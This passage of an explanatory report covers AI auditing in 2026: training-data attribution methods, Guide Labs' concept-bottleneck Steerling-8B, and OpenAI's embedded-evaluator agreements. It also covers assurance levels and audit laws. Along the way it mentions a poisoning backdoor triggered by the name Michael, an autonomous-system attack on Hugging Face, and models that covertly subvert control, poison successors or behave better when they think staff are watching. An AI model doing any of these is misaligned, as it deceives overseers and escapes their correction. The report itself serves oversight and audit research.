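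The Hessian is hard to invert because it has one entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, or about 256 exabytes at 4 bytes each. Inverting it by standard methods takes on the order of $5 \times 10^{29}$ operations, several million times the number needed to train a model of that size. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is not true of large neural networks.

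Practical methods therefore use approximations. EK-FAC uses a simplified Hessian, and TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) tested both in *MAGIC* by removing random sets of training examples, retraining, and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. When they removed 1% of the data for a small image classifier, the best earlier method's predictions correlated at only 0.25 with the actual losses. For a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the earlier methods did no better than guessing. This test is harder than the one these methods were designed for, because it requires predictions for one specific model rather than for the average over many runs with different random seeds.

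### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids the Hessian by following each example's effect through the whole training run. It multiplies each example's loss by a number $w$, which is 1 in the real run and would be 0 if the developer had left the example out. In the training step described earlier, the weight is 0.50, the gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, so the new weight is 0.50 − 0.02$w$. This is 0.48 when $w = 1$, and decreasing $w$ by a small amount raises the new weight by 0.02 times that amount.

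In a long training run, that small change alters the gradients at every later step. MAGIC accounts for this by working backwards from the gradient of the loss on the chosen output with respect to the final weights. At each earlier step, it calculates how much the examples in that batch contributed to the loss, and how a small change in the weights and optimizer state before the step would have altered that loss. It then adds up each training example's contributions to give that example a score.

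When the researchers removed 1% of the training data, the predictions closely matched the results of retraining, with a correlation of 0.96 for the image classifier and 0.97 for the Gemma model. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the method approximates a curved effect with a straight line from the original run.

To explain one output, MAGIC needs 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. For the image classifier, that was 15 minutes on one GPU. Pretraining one recent 8-billion-parameter model took 161,000 GPU-hours, so explaining one of its outputs would take roughly 500,000 to 800,000 GPU-hours. The largest model in the experiments had 2 billion parameters, and the researchers only fine-tuned it with LoRA, so the analysis did not cover its original training data.

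MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect. Some training methods are not smooth without changes. A simple workaround is to start the analysis a few hundred steps into the run, but then MAGIC cannot attribute anything to the data from those first steps.

Another limitation is that MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the effects of removing its members, which cannot work for a poisoned dataset like the one with Michael. Removing either the 5,000 poisoned lists or the 100,000 clean ones reduces the share of German answers from 72% to zero. If the effects added up, removing both groups would reduce the share by an impossible 144 percentage points. An auditor who relied on such scores could still learn that both groups mattered, but might badly misjudge the effect of removing them.

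Auditors may be able to explain many outputs without running a separate backward pass for each. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that one pass can measure the influences on a weighted mixture of outputs. For 100 related outputs, a few well-chosen mixtures may capture most of what 100 separate passes would show. The paper presents two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE is designed to recover the influence scores themselves, which gives more weight to outputs that the data affects strongly. SPELL treats all outputs equally and is designed to predict the results of retraining. Each method beat the alternatives at its own task on an image classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model. Each pass still takes about as much computation as training, or more.

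### What saved checkpoints add

MAGIC works backwards through a training run, so it needs the model's exact state before every step. Saving all these states would take far too much storage for a large model. According to *GUILD* (2026), a paper on choosing training data for imitation learning, MAGIC's underlying algorithm, REPLAY, recomputes each state by loading the most recent checkpoint before it and repeating the updates from there.

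An auditor who replays a training step does the same thing, so a record complete enough for replay can also help explain how the data affected the model. If the training is smooth enough, outsiders could in principle apply MAGIC to OPEN-1B, since its developer has published these materials.

A cheaper method, TracInCP, uses the checkpoints without repeating the steps between them. FG-Trac, the system from Chen and colleagues that logs what happens to each training example, includes a version of it. For a set of checkpoints $C$ with weights $\theta_c$, the influence of training example $j$ on output $i$ is

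$$I(j \to i) = \sum_{c \in C} \nabla \ell(\theta_c, i)^\top\, \nabla \ell(\theta_c, j)$$

The score is high when the two gradients point in similar directions, because a training step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on the other. Suppose a model has two weights and two checkpoints. If the gradients are (2, 1) and (1, 1) at the first checkpoint, their product is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. If they are (1, 0) and (−1, 2) at the second, their product is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 2 = −1. The total is 2, so on balance the training example supported the output.

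TracInCP does not follow how a change at one training step alters later ones, so its estimates are rougher than MAGIC's. Scoring a whole dataset requires a gradient for every example at every checkpoint. With ten checkpoints, that takes about as much computation as ten more passes through the data, though the auditor can reuse the gradients for many outputs. FG-Trac commits the scores along with its other logs, and an auditor with the checkpoints and data could recompute a sample of the scores.

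### A model built around labelled concepts

All these methods are meant to explain a model after it has been trained. In August 2026, the company Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model whose training objectives include interpretability. It uses a concept bottleneck, a layer that represents the model's state as a combination of concepts before the model produces its next word.

The researchers first labelled the training data. They had a language model write about 500 million short tags for passages from 6.6 million documents. They then grouped similar tags, removed incoherent groups and merged duplicates, which left 33,732 labels. A second model applied these labels to about 11 billion passages. Nearly all the labels describe subject matter. About 80 describe tone, 38 describe references to demographic groups, and only 8 relate to alignment, so an auditor looking for a trait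 such as deception would have few labels to work with.

In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well different names fitted the words most typical of each concept. The automatic labels scored 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people scored 3.50, so the labels are probably meaningful to humans. It is less certain that they fit each passage, because an AI judge gave the second model's labels an average relevance score of 2.94 out of 5 on passages that model had not trained on.

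The concept layer splits the model's internal state into a labelled part $k$, an unlabelled part $u$ and a remainder $r$. The unlabelled part consists of about 100,000 further channels, which the model learns to use for whatever the labels miss. To score a possible next token $y$, the model multiplies its state by a list of weights $W_y$, so the score splits in the same way:

$$\text{score}(y) = W_y \cdot k + W_y \cdot u + W_y \cdot r$$

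For example, a score of 6.0 for the word "goal" might consist of 2.5 from labelled concepts, 3.0 from unlabelled channels and 0.5 from the remainder. The auditor can split the 2.5 further, perhaps into 2.0 for football and 0.5 for sports reporting. In the final design, at most 32 labelled concepts and 128 unlabelled channels contribute to each token.

Training penalises the model for missing a passage's labels, for leaving too much to the unlabelled remainder, and for letting that remainder carry the same information as the labelled part. Madsen and colleagues argue that explanations of ordinarily trained models are unreliable partly because the models were never trained to support them.

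The software also traces Steerling-8B's outputs back to the prompt. The model learned to write by filling in masked tokens, so it has a learned representation of "no information here". To measure how much a word in the prompt mattered, the software moves gradually between the mask and the real word and adds up the effect on the output. An ordinary language model has no learned representation of a mask, so replacing a word with zeros may change the output in strange ways that have little to do with the word.

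To trace an output to training data, Steerling-8B retrieves the passages whose representations are most similar to the output's. The researchers say this does not estimate influence, because the required Hessian calculation is intractable at their scale. In a test that used 1,000 passages from the index as queries, the search returned the query passage among its top ten results 96.8% of the time. This shows that the search works, but not that the passages it finds caused an output. The search would probably not connect a German answer with lists of numbers either.

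### How much the labels explain

The contributions add up exactly to the output score by definition, because the remainder is whatever the other two parts leave out. The useful measure is how much of the score comes from parts that a person can read. After the main stages of training, the labelled and unlabelled parts together accounted for 87.6% of the score, ignoring plus and minus signs. This figure would be about the same if the labelled concepts supplied 78% and the unlabelled channels 10%, or the reverse, so it does not show how much came from the labelled concepts alone.

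Madsen and colleagues also tried leaving out the remainder, which automatically raises the figure to 100%. They kept the remainder because the model lost too much capability without it.

Even a labelled concept may carry information that its name doesn't suggest. The researchers give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The contribution calculated for that concept would be correct, but an auditor who trusted the label would miss the bias. The concept layer also doesn't show how the rest of the network arrived at a concept. If Steerling-8B had the German backdoor, the layer might show that a concept for the German language raised the score of a German word. The auditor would have to use the input method to find that the name Michael was responsible, and would first need a conversation that contained the name.

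One way to test whether concepts drive the output is to strengthen one and see whether the text changes. After pretraining, about a third of concepts never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them, and strengthening concepts made the text less fluent. The researchers then trained the model specifically to respond to this strengthening, and its score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines fluency with the presence of the concept. Naming the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 before this extra training.

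### What happens as the model grows

To test whether the concept layer makes models perform worse, Madsen and colleagues trained many small models with and without it, using amounts of computation that spanned three orders of magnitude. They tested the usual design, which writes from left to right, and the mask-filling design used in Steerling-8B. For each amount of computation, they estimated the lowest loss achievable with the best model size. With the left-to-right design, ten times as much computation reduced this loss by about 13% without the concept layer and 15% with it. With the mask-filling design, the reductions were 11% and 15%.

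The researchers conclude that the concept layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. Their measurements support this within the range they tested, where larger models with concepts came slightly closer to matching those without. This is partly because the list of labels stays the same length, so the concept layer's share of the parameters falls from about 89% at the smallest size to 4% in Steerling-8B. The researchers therefore do not expect the faster improvement to continue. Their best forecast from the small models put Steerling-8B's loss at 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

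Four measures of interpretability also improved with computing power in both designs. Larger models were better at detecting labels and at separating the labelled part from the unlabelled part, while more training data helped the labels match the words that each concept favours. If the trend holds, size would make this kind of model easier to read. The results for Steerling-8B itself are more mixed:

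| Measure | After pretraining | After further training on code, mathematics and steering | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labels (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and unlabelled parts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Share of the score outside the remainder (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between labels and favoured words, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

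Overlap was worst in the instruction-following version, the one most people would use. The detection error is also less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 labels are absent from any given passage. If a passage has about eight labels, as in one of the researchers' test sets, a detector that gave every label the same small probability, whatever the text, would have an error of about 0.0023.

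Guide Labs chose these measures, and it has a commercial interest in the results because it offers Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity. None of the four measures tests whether an auditor can find a hidden behaviour. An experiment like AuditBench, with faults implanted in both Steerling-8B and a similar model without a concept layer, would be more informative for auditing.

The Steerling-8B base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, while six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation averaged 57.8%. The gap is about a tenth of the peers' average, but it varies widely between models. Steerling-8B beat LLaMA2 7B by 3.4 percentage points and trailed OLMo 2 7B by 15.7. After instruction tuning, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 45.4% for five peers, a larger gap of about a quarter of the peers'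 average.

These comparisons cannot show how much of the gap is due to the concept layer, because the models also differ in their data, design and computing budgets. Comparing Steerling-8B with a second 8-billion-parameter model, trained identically but without the layer, would isolate the layer's effect. It would not show whether the approach works for models with a trillion parameters or more, over 100 times the size of Steerling-8B, or whether it still works after the long reinforcement learning that developers now use to train models to reason and act.

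## What auditors of the leading developers can see in practice

At the end of 2026, auditors of the largest AI developers depend on access they negotiate with each developer and on records the developer selects. An auditor may be able to question an unreleased model, read its reasoning and look through training logs, but usually cannot independently check whether the logs are complete.

### Four levels of assurance

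The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 describe how far an audit's conclusions depend on trusting the developer.

| Level | What the audit rests on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the developer, with conclusions mainly about one system | The peak of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all leading developers |
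| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the developer's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions again, across all the relevant systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

Most outside assessments were probably below even AAL-1, since they used only public information and public products.

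An auditor can work towards AAL-2 by fairly ordinary means, such as comparing a developer's published claims with its internal test results and interviewing the engineers who ran the tests. These methods work much less well if the developer forges the results and coaches the engineers. AAL-4 requires the auditor to rule that out, which would probably take the technical evidence described earlier: records sealed during training, replays or cryptographic proofs, and an account of what every chip was doing. AAL-3 may need some of this evidence too. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on AAL-3 and AAL-4, and the most advanced developers to run early pilots.

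They also want audit findings to expire. A finding might apply only to one combination of weights, system prompt and safety filter, and lapse as soon as the developer changes any of them.

### From testing before release to working inside the company

For several years, outside access mostly meant a short period of testing before release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has given outside testers early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception, cyberattacks, long autonomous tasks and the planning of laboratory work.

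METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got broader access in early 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating developer let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The developers also described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and it could disclose only the non-public facts that the developers approved.

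Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even thorough tests of a finished model come too late. Its main example is an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The problem arose well before the final checkpoint, so testing that checkpoint could not have caught it. A misaligned model could also do damage while only the developer's staff are using it, for example by poisoning the training of its successor. And some risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of the model in use, and an auditor cannot learn about those by questioning the model.

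On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" the same day.

### What OpenAI agreed to show

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that would work inside the company. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes much of the announcement, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce's own terms.

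| Organisation | What it examines | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models, training checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using interpretability tools | Model internals |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
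| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected tests, and transcripts |

This goes well beyond black-box access to a finished model. METR's part is especially useful because replay and cryptographic proofs still work poorly for reinforcement learning. METR can sample the run's checkpoints and look for misconduct that OpenAI's own monitors missed. It chooses its own priorities within the agreed limits.

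Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo's task is to assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. The first claim is about how training shaped the model, so Apollo needs outside-the-box access to judge it.

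Goodfire acts more as a consultant than as an auditor. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but Cathy O'Neil's warning about auditors who also help fix what they find applies here.

Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot from early December and says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask OpenAI for more access, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. This is a sensible safeguard because it helps readers judge how much to trust a clean result, but it doesn't let Transluce check whether the transcripts and documents it receives are complete.

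### Access to people

Documents are of limited use to an auditor who doesn't know which ones matter. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that a million documents can be as useless as none, because auditors primarily need access to people.

The November agreements restrict evaluators' access to employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, under Apollo's agreement, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal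 Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Employees also need to feel free to answer auditors' questions. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts in ways that had been normal a month earlier. The two sides disagree about what the researchers did, but whoever is right, engineers who are unsure of the rules have a reason to tell auditors less.

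Working on site may also affect how the model under test behaves. In August, Transluce found that leading models adapt their behaviour to the person they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought they were talking to staff of AI companies. An auditor who tests a model from inside the company could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Transcripts of internal use could have the same bias, since they record the model working for the company's own staff.

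### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI were in dispute over the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give, and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decision during ongoing talks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements and a memo in which Nightingale judges the access too narrow to assess Apollo's claims.

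The two positions are partly compatible, because OpenAI could have meant to start with a narrow scope and widen it later. But three of Apollo's four claims cover more than a single piece of training. A model's good behavior in one stage of reinforcement learning would be weak evidence of whether it attempted subversion during months of internal use. Apollo could still report accurately on the part it saw, provided it didn't present its findings as a verdict on all four claims.

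The dispute also shows how little an auditor can do under a voluntary agreement. Transluce can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its terms don't let it appeal to an outside body that could order OpenAI to grant access. An auditor's main leverage is to complain publicly, as Meinke did, or to withdraw.

### Who decides what gets published

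OpenAI can review Transluce's report before publication and request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models that concern Apollo most. The board committee will receive the full report, but if Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers and a released one did not, the public would read only about the released one.

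Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but OpenAI can't request one merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI calls this confirmation an "attestation", but it is only the company's word, unlike an attestation from a chip. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, but OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo must leave it out. Apollo may still state that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

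The developer can also influence when the public learns of a problem. In September, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which is that the company should get time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's training rewards deception, because publishing that finding would give attackers little help.

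### Trade secrets, security and independence

Developers have good reasons not to open everything to outsiders. They spend a great deal of money developing a leading model, and anyone who copies its weights gets the result. A detailed account of its safeguards could also help someone evade them. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects such redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks a proposal that reserves the right to redact has already failed as a safety measure.

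That goes too far, because an auditor can protect secrets without letting the developer choose the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details should stay confidential, and suggest showing the most sensitive ones only to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. An AI system could also analyse material that outsiders may not read and report only the result. The board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full audit report, and the public would get a redacted one. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled terms. Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually reduce the need for disclosure, but they are not ready for models of this size.

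Redaction is easier to accept if someone other than the developer can review it. When OpenAI redacts part of Transluce's report, the board committee can compare the redacted version with the original. But the committee belongs to the foundation connected with OpenAI, so a regulator would be a more independent reviewer.

Close contact with the developer can also make auditors less independent. Chiodo worries that evaluators who have a desk at the company and join its Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have become friends, and Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Money could have a similar effect. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot beyond computing power, equipment and a place to work, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose all financial ties and that people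 wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also recommend that auditors be supervised by a non-profit body modelled on the one that oversees American financial auditors, with standards approved by the government.

### A promise to hire auditors by the end of the year

In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX committed to hiring an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a White House statement described by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By the same date, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

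The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for an audit as narrow as the one Meinke describes. Outsiders will need to see the contracts' terms on access and publication to judge what the promise is worth.

Congress is considering a stronger requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits.

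### What the law requires

Existing laws mostly require developers to describe what they do. Of the laws in the table, only Illinois's will require regular checks by an outsider.

| Law | What it requires | Developer's statement or outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, and incident reports | Statement, with protection for whistleblowers |
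| New York, RAISE Act | A published safety framework and incident reports | Statement |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar documents, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | Outside check |
| European Union, AI Act | Technical documentation, a public summary of the training data, and notice of very large training runs | Statement, which the European Commission has powers to check |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to use any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains the reasoning behind the law. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The verification part is less developed, and the paper concludes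 that California needs to strengthen it. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, but enforcing that ban depends on someone discovering them.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Although the deadline is shorter, the report is still the developer's own account of what happened.

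The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws, adds in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that the law sets rules for auditors' access and for keeping and publishing the results. The coalition describes the auditors' job as verifying that a company follows its safety protocols and complies with the law. An audit of this kind could establish that the developer ran the tests it promised in its framework, but not necessarily which data went into the model.

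The audits will also depend on who is allowed to carry them out. California has passed two more laws, one to develop standards for auditors and one to create a public register and ban unregistered firms from auditing AI. Virginia has asked a commission to recommend a licensing system. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. Qualified people are scarce, so a register may fill slowly.

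The EU's AI Act (2024) requires more information about training than the state laws do. The developer of a general-purpose model must document its design, training methods, data sources and computing power, and give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also publish a summary of the training data. In the Commission's template for this summary, larger companies list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content collected. Obscure websites that supplied 250 poisoned documents would probably not be on that list. The law doesn't make outside verification of the developer's account routine, but if the documentation is not enough to judge whether a developer complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can demand access to the model and its source code.

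The Act also presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. This triggers further duties, including testing the model for such risks and reporting serious incidents. California's law uses a threshold of $10^{26}$. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

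$$6 \times (4 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. An auditor can easily repeat this multiplication, but the number of tokens comes from the developer. To get under the European threshold, the developer would have to claim fewer than about 4.2 trillion tokens, so the true figure would be about 3.6 times the declared one. If the developer had committed to its training records and the auditor could check them with the protocol that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, four random checks would have about a 99% chance of exposing a lie of that size. The Act doesn't require developers to keep records in a form that allows such checks.
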